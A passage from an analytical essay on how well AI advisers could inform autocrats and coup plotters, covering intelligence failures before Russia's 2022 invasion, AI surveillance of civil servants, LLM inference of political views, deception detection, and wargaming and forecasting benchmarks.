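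R > w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)] × (w + π)

Suppose q is 30%, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 4. A lieutenant who is right 95% of the time will lie for any reward above about 1.6, because the danger he sees is real 89% of the time and betrayal is fairly safe. If he is right only 60% of the time, the danger he sees is real only 39% of the time. Lying is then much riskier, and he will hold out for a reward of about 8.8.

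Competent advisers are therefore more dangerous to the ruler, and a ruler with more to lose will choose less competent ones. Repression gives a ruler more to lose, because a leader who has killed rivals can expect to be killed after losing power. Rulers who repress more therefore choose worse advisers, and end up in what Egorov and Sonin call an "informational bubble". They cite evidence that autocrats' policies tend to get worse towards the end of their rule. Francisco Franco is a partial exception, since he appointed capable economic reformers in Spain in the late 1950s, but Egorov and Sonin note that repression had fallen sharply by then.

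An AI adviser might escape this trade-off, since it could be highly competent without wanting a post in the next government. In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026), Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, says that governments that use machines for surveillance may depend less on human agents with interests of their own. A ruler would still have to trust whoever built the machine not to give it secret loyalties.

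If subordinates write the reports that an AI adviser uses, their incentives affect its advice. Suppose bad news has to pass through three levels of officials, each of whom changes it to good news 30% of the time. Only 34% of bad news reaches the ruler. If the true situation is bad half the time, there is still a 40% chance that it is bad when the report is good, so the ruler learns very little from good news. Bad news is completely reliable in this example because nobody invents it.

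Officials sometimes invent information in their reports. Anastasopoulos and Lian observe that local officials play down trouble when leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. An AI adviser that knows what leaders are demanding can discount the reports accordingly, but it can't tell which of the reassuring ones are true. To do better, it would have to see the original reports before anyone altered them, and the ruler would need to overrule the officials who control them.

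### What the Kremlin heard before February 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the best-documented recent case of this kind, though much of the evidence comes from Russia's opponents. *Russia's Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed* (Miller and Belton, 2022) is a Washington Post investigation that drew partly on intercepted Russian communications. It reports that in the last days before the invasion, officers of the FSB, Russia's main security service, told informants in Kyiv to get out of the city and leave the keys to their homes behind. The FSB expected its own people to need the homes while they installed a new government.

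The FSB had access to polling that should have worried it. In January 2022, a polling company with close ties to the service asked Ukrainians whether they were prepared to defend their country, and 48% said yes. The FSB nevertheless kept telling the Kremlin that Ukrainians would welcome a takeover, according to Ukrainian and Western officials who spoke to The Washington Post. It is unclear whether anyone passed the results on. The Post's reporters left open whether the FSB had failed to understand how hard Ukraine would fight, or had understood but could not bring itself to tell Vladimir Putin.

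Other accounts support both explanations. An investigation by the Russian outlet IStories, summarised in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IStories* (2022), described the responsible FSB department as generally incompetent and known for "selling air" instead of reliable information. Jack Watling, Oleksandr Danylyuk and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, found a systemic habit among Russian spies of exaggerating successes and hiding weaknesses from superiors, according to RUSI's *Russia’s spy operations have a major weakness*. The spies had told their bosses, for example, that their network of agents in Ukraine would actively help an invasion.

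But the BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts* reports, from the same RUSI research, that at least one official asked Putin to delay the invasion. The head of the foreign intelligence service told him that the service needed more time to prepare, and Putin refused. Egorov and Sonin add that he ignored military and foreign policy experts, in public and in private, unless they fully supported the war. Asking for more time is a milder warning than predicting failure, but it shows that missing information was only part of the problem.

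An AI adviser would have helped in only some of these situations. If FSB analysts misread the polls, a better analyst could have corrected them, since nearly half of Ukrainians saying they would fight was an obvious warning. If the FSB kept the polls to itself, an adviser in the Kremlin would have needed direct access to them, and one that read only the FSB's briefings would probably have repeated their mistake. Public surveys and Ukraine's eight years of fighting in the Donbas might still have made it cautious. If Putin had already made up his mind, even accurate advice would not have changed his decision.

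Afterwards the FSB's leaders kept their posts, according to the Post's investigation. There were reports that the head of its Ukraine operations had been under house arrest, but American officials saw no sign that Putin had held anyone responsible. Andrei Soldatov, a journalist who covers the Russian services, told RFE/RL that the FSB and the Kremlin wanted to present this story, since officially everything was going to plan. A government that admits no errors doesn't keep a record of who was wrong. That makes it harder for any adviser to improve, and an AI system needs such a record to learn which department to distrust.

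### Officials who leak, delay or refuse

Surveillance may be better at detecting what officials do than what they think. Nagawa argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (October 2026) that civil servants have been a neglected protection for democracy because they can leak documents, work slowly on abusive orders or refuse to carry them out. They can do this because politicians don't fully see their preferences or behaviour, and Nagawa thinks AI is making both easier to see. States are collecting more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records once kept in separate systems. Leaders with little respect for the law can then identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

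The base-rate problem does little to protect these officials. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 civil servants are quietly delaying an order, and a system recognises delay with 90% accuracy. It flags 90 of the 100 and also 90 of the other 900, who may be ill or overworked. Half the flags are right, whereas an equally accurate system was right about only 8% of the officers it flagged. Delay is easier to detect than a private intention to join a coup, partly because it is more common and partly because it shows in the dates on files.

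A ruler may also care less about mistakes than Anastasopoulos and Lian suppose. Dismissing 90 innocent officials seriously harms a government that needs their skills, but a leader with 180 loyal replacements waiting may see it as an opportunity. The remaining officials will probably work faster whether or not the system can detect delay, because they can't be sure that it doesn't.

Surveillance can therefore make an incumbent more secure but no better informed. Officials who stop resisting out of fear also stop revealing their objections. A president who sees every order carried out promptly may conclude that the civil service agrees, and then be surprised when it refuses one, as Ceauşescu was by the jeering. But if fear keeps everyone obedient through the crisis, this ignorance won't hurt the president. Nagawa's argument is strongest for routine orders, where each official is alone and the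 records are good. It is weaker for unusual orders such as closing a parliament, because nobody has records of how people behaved in earlier cases.

Nagawa argues that the laws protecting civil servants' independence need updating now that governments hold so much data about their own staff. Traditional protections mostly restrict the reasons for which a government can dismiss or demote someone. They do little to stop a leader from using data to identify whom to remove and then looking for a lawful reason. New protections would have to apply earlier, by limiting what data a government may collect about its officials, which records it may combine and who may search them.

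Such rules also limit the information available to an incumbent's AI adviser. The 25 weak clues about the commander, for example, were valuable only in combination. If the law keeps such clues in separate offices and forbids anyone to combine them for political purposes, an adviser that obeys the law has too little evidence to justify acting, however intelligent it is.

Governments need to investigate some of their own officials, since a few are spies or plotters. A legal limit could still let investigators examine one person's records when they have specific grounds for suspicion and an independent judge agrees, while forbidding searches of the whole civil service for signs of disloyalty. Investigators would miss some traitors who give no specific grounds for suspicion until it is too late. However, these mass searches produce the most false accusations, and AI is most reliable at the targeted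 searches that would remain legal.

A privacy law may not stop a leader who is ready to break the constitution. If a government has already combined its staff records, a president can misuse them in an afternoon, and a rule against it may be the only obstacle. If the records are still in separate systems, someone has to order the merger, and technicians and lawyers in several agencies have to carry it out. Any of them could refuse or tell a journalist, and the president doesn't yet have the combined records that would show who will.

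## Can an AI find out what it has not been told?

The adviser in the earlier examples worked from a file that someone else had compiled, whereas Kastner's imagined superintelligence looks for whatever information is missing. If real systems could do the same, each better model would gather more of the information it needed, and missing information would limit its advice less.

Inference from the traces people leave, such as forum posts or votes, can bring an AI adviser closer to the limit those traces set on its advice. It cannot raise that limit, because processing data cannot add information about its source (the data-processing inequality), but collecting new information can. The existing traces may still contain far more than anyone has extracted from them so far.

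### What models can infer from traces

Language models can often tell which party someone supports from posts that aren't about politics. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o posts by 3,511 Debate.org users who had named their party and by about 2,000 Reddit users active in strongly partisan forums. They scored its guesses with F1, which combines the share of a group's members that a system finds with the share of its labels that are right. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

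GPT-4o scored 0.61 when inferring a Reddit user's political allegiance from their comments in one non-political forum. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident judgements about each user. The same step raised the score on Debate.org from 0.62 to 0.69. Weak clues were more informative together, as they were for the commander with 25 clues. But all these people had shown their allegiance openly somewhere, and Lee and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for people less willing to reveal it. The allegiance of a general who has kept quiet about politics for 30 years is much harder to infer.

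Models can also identify the person behind an anonymized online profile. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, removed names and links, and asked AI agents with web access to identify each person. The agents named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess about the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. Lermen and colleagues think AI mainly makes identification cheaper, since the agents used the kinds of clue a skilled investigator would notice.

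Those users had not tried to stay anonymous, which made them easier to find. People who write more are also easier to identify. In a test that matched two sets of film discussions by the same Reddit users, the system identified 3% of those who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Politicians have a larger public record than most people. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) predicted members' votes using only public information about them and the content of debates. Its predictions reached an F1 score of 0.79, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). But a system can predict many votes just by knowing each member's party. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) compared a model's estimates of Swiss politicians' ideology with their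 voting records. The model performed worst on the Social Democrats, partly because it captured differences within that party less well than within others. An adviser needs to know those differences to judge which members might break with their leaders.

### Why a decision is harder to infer than an attitude

A person's identity doesn't change from one post to the next, and party loyalty rarely does, so each trace a person leaves is evidence about the same fact, and the errors tend to cancel out. But a commander's decision on the night of a coup happens only once, and it depends on other commanders as well as on his own attitudes.

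Even in ordinary surveys, much of what people say is specific to the question. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used data on about 2,000 people who answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. It first subtracted the average answer to each question, which a system can predict without knowing anything about the individual. About 61% of the remaining variation was stable across the two occasions. Nearly all of this stable part concerned how a person answered a particular question, and only a little came from a general tendency to answer high or low.

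A language model given a detailed description of each person recovered about a third of the general tendency in people's answers, but only a tenth of the part specific to each question. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of that question-specific part. The model did much better on questions about which policies people supported than on the other questions, so an AI adviser may be better at inferring people's political opinions than other things about them.

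Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to imitate that person in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the imitation and the real person was 0.20. On average, these imitations were no more accurate than imitations based on 14 demographic facts such as age, income and party.

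A correlation can be converted into a rough success rate. Suppose an adviser has to say whether someone is above or below the middle of a group on some scale, and its predictions have a correlation r with the truth. If both follow bell curves, the adviser is right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

With a correlation of 0.20, this is about 56%, hardly better than tossing a coin.

Suppose an adviser knew every officer's attitude to the president perfectly. Suppose also that half of the officers would obey an order to close parliament, and that attitude explains a quarter of the variation in how inclined they are to obey (r = 0.5). The adviser would predict about two-thirds of the officers correctly. It could be 88% sure that an officer more loyal than 98% of his colleagues would obey, but only 56% sure about an officer more loyal than 60% of them. Inference therefore works best on the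 most committed people, whose views are often well known already, and worst on the waverers, who matter most if a coup is a coordination game.

### When nobody can ask

Having a child is also a private decision, but most people have little reason to lie about their plans. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. All the teams used a survey of 1,382 people, and some later used government registers covering about six million.

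The best model based on the registers found 64% of the people who went on to have a child, and only 55% of the people it predicted would have a child had one. A language model trained on the same records did slightly worse. The best survey model found 66%, and 91% of the people it predicted would have a child had one. When the organisers tested the best register model and the best survey model on the same people, the register model made larger errors.

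Unlike the registers, the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. A simple formula using only that answer did better than most of the entries. When the organisers removed the answer from the data given to two of the strongest models, their performance dropped substantially, and none of the other survey data made up for it. An adviser in a struggle for power is like the teams that didn't have that answer. It may have years of records on an officer, but it would learn most from his stated intention, and he has more reason to lie about that than about anything else.

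Births may be particularly hard to predict, but most of the 484 outcomes that Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) studied were not very predictable either. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they used records of American children from birth to age nine to predict outcomes at age 15, including school suspensions and household income. They had more than 15,000 variables and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The complex models typically did little better than a very simple one.

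These results don't prove that human decisions are unpredictable in principle. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this point about an earlier contest using the same American data, and notes that larger datasets with more informative variables might give better predictions. Sivak and colleagues estimated how much of their error came from biological chance, such as how long conception takes. If that had been the only source of error, predictions from the registers could have reached an F1 score of at least 0.88. The best model reached 0.59. Better data or methods could in theory close much of that gap.

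The fertility teams could learn from the recorded decisions of millions of people. But an adviser predicting what officers will do has little comparable data, because few serving officers anywhere have ever received an order to close a parliament.

### Testing trustworthiness directly

Governments have long hoped to avoid such guesswork by testing whether a person is telling the truth. In July 2026 the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, according to declassified slides and earlier official statements described in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026). Critics, including national security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors, argue that such tools lack scientific support, will compound errors and may violate civil liberties.

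On 30 September the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for American security clearances, said that its work on modernising the polygraph did not include generative AI, such as language models, or the analysis of voices or facial expressions, but that it would keep watching those technologies. It did not address the slides' other AI models, which look for signs of deception in speech and writing, so it is unclear how much of the plan remains. The agency has also funded research on a system that would score people's credibility based on their eye movements, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*.

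People are poor at spotting lies, with an accuracy of about 54%, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025). It adds that there is little evidence on how well language models do in real settings when they can also see and hear the speaker. There is plenty of evidence on text alone. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 models that classified written or transcribed statements as true or false. Average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies, compared with 70% or 71% for older methods in which trained people score statements by hand. Language models did slightly worse than simple statistical ones, though most of the language models had no special training for the task and the review covers research only up to March 2025.

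Suppose the commander in the earlier example promises to support the president's move, and a system judges whether he means it. If the system is right 74% of the time, its verdict is worth about 0.13, a little over half the value of the informant who is right 80% of the time. Loconte and colleagues found that a model's accuracy dropped by up to 4.7 percentage points on a new dataset. At 70% accuracy the verdict is worth 0.06, and below about 67% it is worth nothing, because even a favourable verdict would not justify acting.

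Real accuracy could well be lower than that. Some models that worked on one kind of lie did no better than chance on another, and more than 40% of the research reports used fake reviews. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully check. When nine statements in ten had the same correct answer, the models averaged about 84%, which is worse than always giving the more common answer. This is a serious weakness if most officers are loyal.

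*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes research in which AI was only slightly better than chance at detecting deception in hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80% accurate on statements from real trials. However, researchers often use the court's decision to label trial statements as true or false, so a model can score well by agreeing with the court, including when the court was wrong.

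Even a perfect lie detector would not show what the commander will do, because he could tell the truth about his plans and still change his mind when he sees what the others are doing.

A commentary in Defense One (2025) argues that the polygraph's power lies in creating the conditions in which people confess, so much of its usefulness may not come from detecting lies. It describes applicants for security clearances who volunteered information about old drug use or undeclared relationships after an examiner suggested that their charts showed an anomaly. On this account, the polygraph is mainly a way of collecting information, and it depends on the examiner's authority. Plotters have no such authority over the people whose loyalty they want to test.

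### Vetting professors

The Pentagon also plans to use AI to check the researchers it funds for ties to foreign governments, according to *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026). A watchdog had found that two overseers were not enough to vet 27,000 Pentagon research awards.

Finding omissions is a more promising job for AI than detecting lies, because much of the evidence is on record. A system can compare a professor's declared funding with published papers and flag an affiliation that the professor left out. Interpreting that affiliation is harder. A joint project can be ordinary science or a cover for espionage, and the Pentagon's rules bar it from refusing funding merely because a researcher co-wrote a paper with a scientist based in China. David Cattler, who led the Pentagon's vetting agency until September 2025, told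 Sternstein that automated tools are extremely useful for finding patterns in large datasets, but should support the human analysts who assess context and intent.

Some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, in which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges. An AI system that learned about the charges but not their outcomes might repeat those mistakes much faster than people made them.

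### What intelligence agencies do with AI

Intelligence agencies already hold a great deal of information, and they reveal little about how they use AI to search it. The campaign group Privacy International investigated this in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 report that focuses on the UK. The report relied on leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements.

Some uses have been publicly reported. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 said their agencies used AI to summarise material, generate ideas and help identify key information in a "sea of data". The Financial Times reported in 2021 that the British government had contracted Amazon to host data for its intelligence agencies. American officials reportedly used AI in early 2025 to review the social media accounts of people with student visas.

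Privacy International is more cautious about what the agencies can do with all this, saying that their AI can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. These are reasonable guesses, since companies sell software for similar purposes, but public evidence does not show how accurate the results are or how often officials act on them.

Other uses are proposals or fears. SCSP, a Washington think tank, recommends in *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) that AI process data and make the first contact with possible human sources, while intelligence officers handle the delicate judgements and relationships. The journalist James Ball imagines the FBI using hundreds of AI-run fake accounts to gain protest organisers' trust and learn their plans, in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026). He calls this a near-future hypothetical, but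 argues that all the necessary technology already exists and is in widespread use.

Ball also explains why earlier mass surveillance produced so little. When Edward Snowden revealed how much data the US National Security Agency was collecting, the agency struggled to give Congress examples of success. Its best was detecting a single $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. The agency had collected far more than its analysts could examine. Better AI could make a great difference to an organisation in that position without any new collection.

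Incumbents can also propose laws to expand what they may collect, which a plotter can't do. In the Netherlands, the body that oversees the two intelligence services found in 2026 that they were not complying with the law on bulk datasets, large collections of data mostly about people the services are not investigating. Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026) reports that too many staff had access, and that the services kept data too long and used it for the wrong purposes. The defence minister has nevertheless set out plans to let the services collect data on anyone they consider a threat without prior permission, according to DutchNews (2026). The minister said the aim was to counter "obvious adversaries" such as Russia and China, but the watchdogs are alarmed.

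### Why collection favours people who already have access

Better analysis is worth more to someone who has more information. Weighing all 25 clues about the commander was worth about 0.35 to the president. For a plotter facing the same choice with only three such clues, the best advice would be to act only if all three point to support, which is worth about 0.05. The same AI system is therefore worth more than six times as much to the president as to the plotter. If both sides get a better model, the gap between them may grow.

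Incumbents can also follow up on what the system finds. If it detects that two officers have started meeting, investigators can look for records of the meetings or question one of the officers to check whether the system was right, then use the result to improve its next judgement. Repeating this many times could considerably increase how much the system can find out, and this is the most realistic version of Kastner's argument. But it depends on the state's legal powers and staff as much as on intelligence, and people who notice the attention will become more careful.

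A plotter's adviser can suggest good questions, but asking any of them may expose the plot. An AI system makes it easier to ask many at once, which increases the risk. It could reduce the risk by choosing safer people to ask, but only if it knew whom the plotter can trust, and it lacks that information.

Inferring opinions from public material, such as old speeches, is safer for plotters because it alerts nobody. But it reveals little about military officers, who have good reason not to post their opinions.

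A president planning a self-coup could also use AI to avoid leaks. Officials asked to find out which judges would accept an unlawful order may talk to a journalist, but an AI system could run the search regardless of its purpose. Legal limits on combining records therefore matter more when fewer officials are in a position to expose the plan.

### Which inputs can improve

Neither inference nor collection helps equally with the three kinds of information an adviser needs.

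| Input | What inference can add | What collection can add | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elites' loyalties | Political leanings of people who speak, write or vote in public | Contacts, private remarks, answers to questions | Outsiders from inference, incumbents from collection |
| Security forces' dispositions | The most committed supporters and opponents | Fresher reports, but not decisions nobody has made yet | Incumbents, modestly |
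| Opponents' plans | Rough guesses about aims and timing | Drafts, messages and orders | Incumbents, by a wide margin |

A new model might score higher only because it gets more out of the same records, so higher scores alone would not show that the ceiling had moved. Researchers can separate the two effects by changing the model and the records one at a time. When Lermen and colleagues had a model reason harder about the same profiles, it extracted more from them, and the share of people it identified at 99% precision rose from 36% to 45%.

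In Ahn and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, adding information improved predictions more than switching models did. In one dataset, giving a model each person's full survey record raised the share of individual variation it explained from 0.1% to 4.4%. Other models with the same records, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. A simple statistical model explained 9% when it could also learn from other people's answers to the questions it was predicting. These tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

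A test of whether an AI can infer political decisions would have to involve people with something to hide. Party rebellions in parliament would be a good first test, because rebels often conceal their intentions before a vote, but the votes are public afterwards. The AI would have to name the rebels before each vote, in parliaments it had not trained on, and do better than simply guessing that the usual rebels will rebel again. If it could do this using only public speeches and votes, it would be able to infer more than current studies suggest. If it also needed private messages, the improvement would come from collecting more information, and would mostly benefit people with access to such messages.

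## How good is AI advice when information is missing or contradictory?

Researchers can measure how much an adviser depends on its facts by removing some of them and asking for advice again. One such test concerns battles rather than coups, but the problem is similar because a commander also has to act on incomplete and partly false information about what other people will do.

### Removing facts from a battle

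For *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, using conflict databases and Red Cross legal cases. To protect sensitive information, they replaced the names of countries, places and people with labels such as "Nation A". They also discarded scenarios if tests showed that models remembered the original conflicts from training. In one scenario, which resembles the 2008 battle for the capital of Chad, government troops are defending a presidential palace against rebels who have cut off their supplies. The model must plan how to reopen the supply route without endangering a crowded hospital behind the rebels' position.

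Li and colleagues ran the test on nine models in January and February 2026. Three were leading commercial models, three were large open-weight models and three were small enough to run on a laptop. Each plan could earn up to ten points: three for choosing the right targets, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting the side's own troops. Li and colleagues then converted the totals to a scale from 0 to 1.

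After a round with complete scenarios, the researchers removed 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the text by deleting whole sentences, the same ones for every model. In a separate round, they replaced the same shares of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from sources that looked credible.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine, scored 0.84 with complete scenarios, 0.82 with 20% of the facts missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. Contradictions lowered its score more, to 0.48 when 40% of the facts were contradicted. Under the same contradictions, the small model Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.17 to 0.06.

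Li and colleagues also read the plans to see what had gone wrong. When much of a scenario was missing, the models focused on whatever number remained and did not become more cautious or request clarification. If the troop counts remained but the sentences about terrain and nearby civilians were missing, a model would often decide by comparing the counts alone. When reports conflicted, the models tended to follow one of them and ignore the conflict, without assessing which source was more reliable.

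A political adviser with the same habit would count the president's battalions and pay too little attention to whether they would obey.

### How much would a perfect adviser lose?

Any adviser does worse with fewer facts. Li and colleagues report neither a human score nor the best possible score for the same incomplete scenarios, so their results don't show how much of Claude's fall from 0.84 to 0.52 was unavoidable given the missing facts and how much came from poor reasoning.

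The earlier example of the commander shows how much worse advice can get without any error in reasoning. The president had 25 independent clues about the commander's loyalty, each 60% reliable, and the best possible advice from all of them was worth about 0.35. The table lists Claude's scores next to those of a perfect adviser who loses some of the clues.

| Share of facts removed | Clues left | Value of perfect advice | Claude Opus 4.6 in WARBENCH |
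|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| 40% | 15 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 60% | 10 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

With 60% of the clues gone, the perfect adviser loses almost half of the original value, while Claude lost 38% of its score. The two scales measure different things, so Claude's smaller loss does not mean that it reasoned perfectly. But a 38% drop is not, by itself, evidence of bad reasoning.

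False reports would also hurt a perfect adviser more than missing ones. Suppose someone reverses each of the 25 clues with 40% probability, and the adviser knows this but can't tell which ones were reversed. Each clue is then right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and the best possible advice is worth about 0.005, or almost nothing. An adviser who trusts every clue as much as before does worse, losing about 0.08 on average, because the president acts too often.

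How an adviser handles conflicting reports is therefore better evidence of its reasoning than the size of the fall. By that standard the models reasoned badly, because following one report and ignoring the other disregards the conflict, which is itself a sign that something is wrong. However, Li and colleagues do not say how often each failure occurred.

Some of the failures had causes other than missing facts. In the palace scenario, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the complete text and proposed tricking the rebels into expecting a helicopter attack, even though it had noted that a dust storm was keeping the helicopters on the ground. The rebels would also have known this.

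The scoring has weaknesses too. The marking scheme gives no points for admitting uncertainty or asking for more information, although Li and colleagues criticise the models for doing neither. The three AI models that did the marking were also among the nine being tested. Human experts checked AI judges on 27 scenarios, and judges using the experts' checklist agreed with them 89% of the time on average, but that check covered only whether a plan broke the laws of war. Nobody has shown that experienced officers would rank the plans in the same order as the AI markers.

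Letting the models reason at length before answering helped very little. It raised the average score of the five models that had a reasoning mode by 0.02, and Claude's score from 0.84 to 0.85. These comparisons used complete scenarios, so longer reasoning may help more when facts are missing. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

### Following a war as it happened

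Even with complete information, all nine models scored lowest on what WARBENCH calls hybrid or grey-zone conflicts, where it is often unclear who is fighting and for what. WARBENCH included only 12 of these scenarios, but a study of a real war provides similar evidence.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, followed the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. No model could have learned the outcome in training. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, partly by asking five people in the Middle East which events had most changed their view of the war. At each moment they gave five models the news published up to then and asked questions such as whether Gulf states would become targets. The models had to answer 42 questions in all, each with a probability.

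A model's score was 1 minus the average gap between the probabilities it gave and the outcomes, where an outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Always answering 50% would score 0.50. The models averaged 0.72 overall and 0.79 on economic questions. They scored only 0.67 both on whether the war would spread to new countries or weapons and on what political leaders would do. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that the models are more reliable on economics and logistics than in ambiguous political settings with many actors.

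This agrees with the theory that a decision is harder to predict when it depends on other people's decisions, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Only nine questions were about economics and seven about political leaders, and some of the economic ones were easy, such as whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile. The scoring also rewards overstating one's confidence. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.58 by saying 70% and 0.70 by saying 100%. The researchers treat the scores as secondary to their reading of the answers, and warn that an event that had not happened by their cut-off could still happen.

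Their study is more useful for comparing models that had the same inputs. On 27 February they asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions and diplomacy to force. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave a lot of weight to reports of progress in the talks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that the American military build-up had created a momentum of its own. The attack came the next day. Claude scored 0.81 on the 27 February questions and GPT-5.4 scored 0.63, a difference their inputs cannot explain. But on 3 March, when the questions were about more countries joining the war, Claude scored 0.35, the lowest result of any model at any point.

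The average score fell from 0.71 to 0.61 as the pool of news articles grew from 158 at the first moment to 1,787 at the last. The questions also changed, so this is not a fair test of whether the extra articles helped. To test that, the researchers would have had to ask the same questions with and without them.

### Models that know more than they say

To find out whether a model lacks a fact or fails to use it, researchers need a setting where they know both the truth and the best move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used three games with hidden information. In the simplest, the model and an opponent each repeatedly choose A or B. The model sees the payoffs and all the past moves, but it isn't told the fixed probabilities with which the opponent chooses. The others were a poker game with hidden cards and The Chameleon, a party game in which the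 players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

To measure what information three open-weight models had about a hidden fact, the researchers asked each model for its estimate. They also trained a probe, a simple statistical tool that predicts the hidden fact from the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a move. The probe was more accurate than the model's own answer for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe.

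The models also made poor use of their internal estimates. Llama 3.1 70B scored about 34 in the A-or-B game, on a scale where choosing at random scores 0 and playing perfectly against a known opponent scores 100. It would have scored about 97 if it had made the best reply to the estimate that the probe found inside it. Across the three models, acting on the probe's estimate would have scored higher than the model's actual play in about 95% of games.

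This is the ideal comparison that WARBENCH lacks. The information ceiling was close to 100, so nearly all of Llama's shortfall came from poor use of information it already had. Part of the cause was the models' trivial bias towards whichever action was labelled A. But telling a model in words what the probe had found did not reliably improve its play.

In long games, the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover from inside Llama, and those in the middle were the hardest. The models also responded less to new evidence as a game went on. By the tenth round of the A-or-B game, their internal updates matched those that probability theory requires less than half as well as they had at the start. An adviser with these weaknesses would be unreliable in a crisis that lasted weeks, since it might keep its first impression of a general and overlook a report from the middle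 of the month.

Still, these results do not show that an AI adviser has hidden information about which generals are loyal. Sobotka and colleagues could train their probe only because they knew the hidden fact in hundreds of games, and no ruler has a list of hundreds of generals whose loyalties are known. The models were also small by the standards of late 2026 and were prompted to reply with only their move, which left no room to reason first.

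Newer models seem to do better. Outsiders can't see the internal numbers of GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model, so the researchers compared its stated estimates with its play. The gap between the two largely closed in games with two possible actions but reopened in games with three. If the gap keeps shrinking, a larger share of the remaining errors will come from missing information.

### The same model with and without news

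Forecasting measures more directly how much information helps. Researchers can ask a model the same question twice, once with only what it learned in training and once with access to recent news. The difference in accuracy shows how much the news helped that model, though a perfect adviser might get more out of the same articles.

Two large comparisons appeared in autumn 2026. In September, *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 events from between March and June, all taken from Polymarket, a market where people bet on what will happen. When given tools, the models could search a dated news archive, read articles and run calculations. In October, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) put 287 questions to eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models had to answer as if it were 1 July 2026,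 and could search an archive and web pages that the researchers had screened for later information.

Both teams used the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, for which lower is better. Their versions have different ranges, but a simple conversion makes them roughly comparable. If B is a model's score and B₀ is the score from giving every outcome the same probability, the share of the error that the model removes is

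1 − B / B₀

A model that does no better than an uninformed guess gets 0%, and a perfect forecaster gets 100%.

| Model | Test | Error removed without news | Error removed with news |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ye and colleagues, September 2026 | −4% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Ye and colleagues, September 2026 | 6% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | Ye and colleagues, September 2026 | 9% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ye and colleagues, September 2026 | 16% | 28% |
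| Kimi K3 | Wang and colleagues, October 2026 | 5% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Wang and colleagues, October 2026 | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Wang and colleagues, October 2026 | 17% | 31% |

Every model in both tests did better with news. For GPT-6 Astra, the best forecaster in the October test, news nearly doubled the share of error removed.

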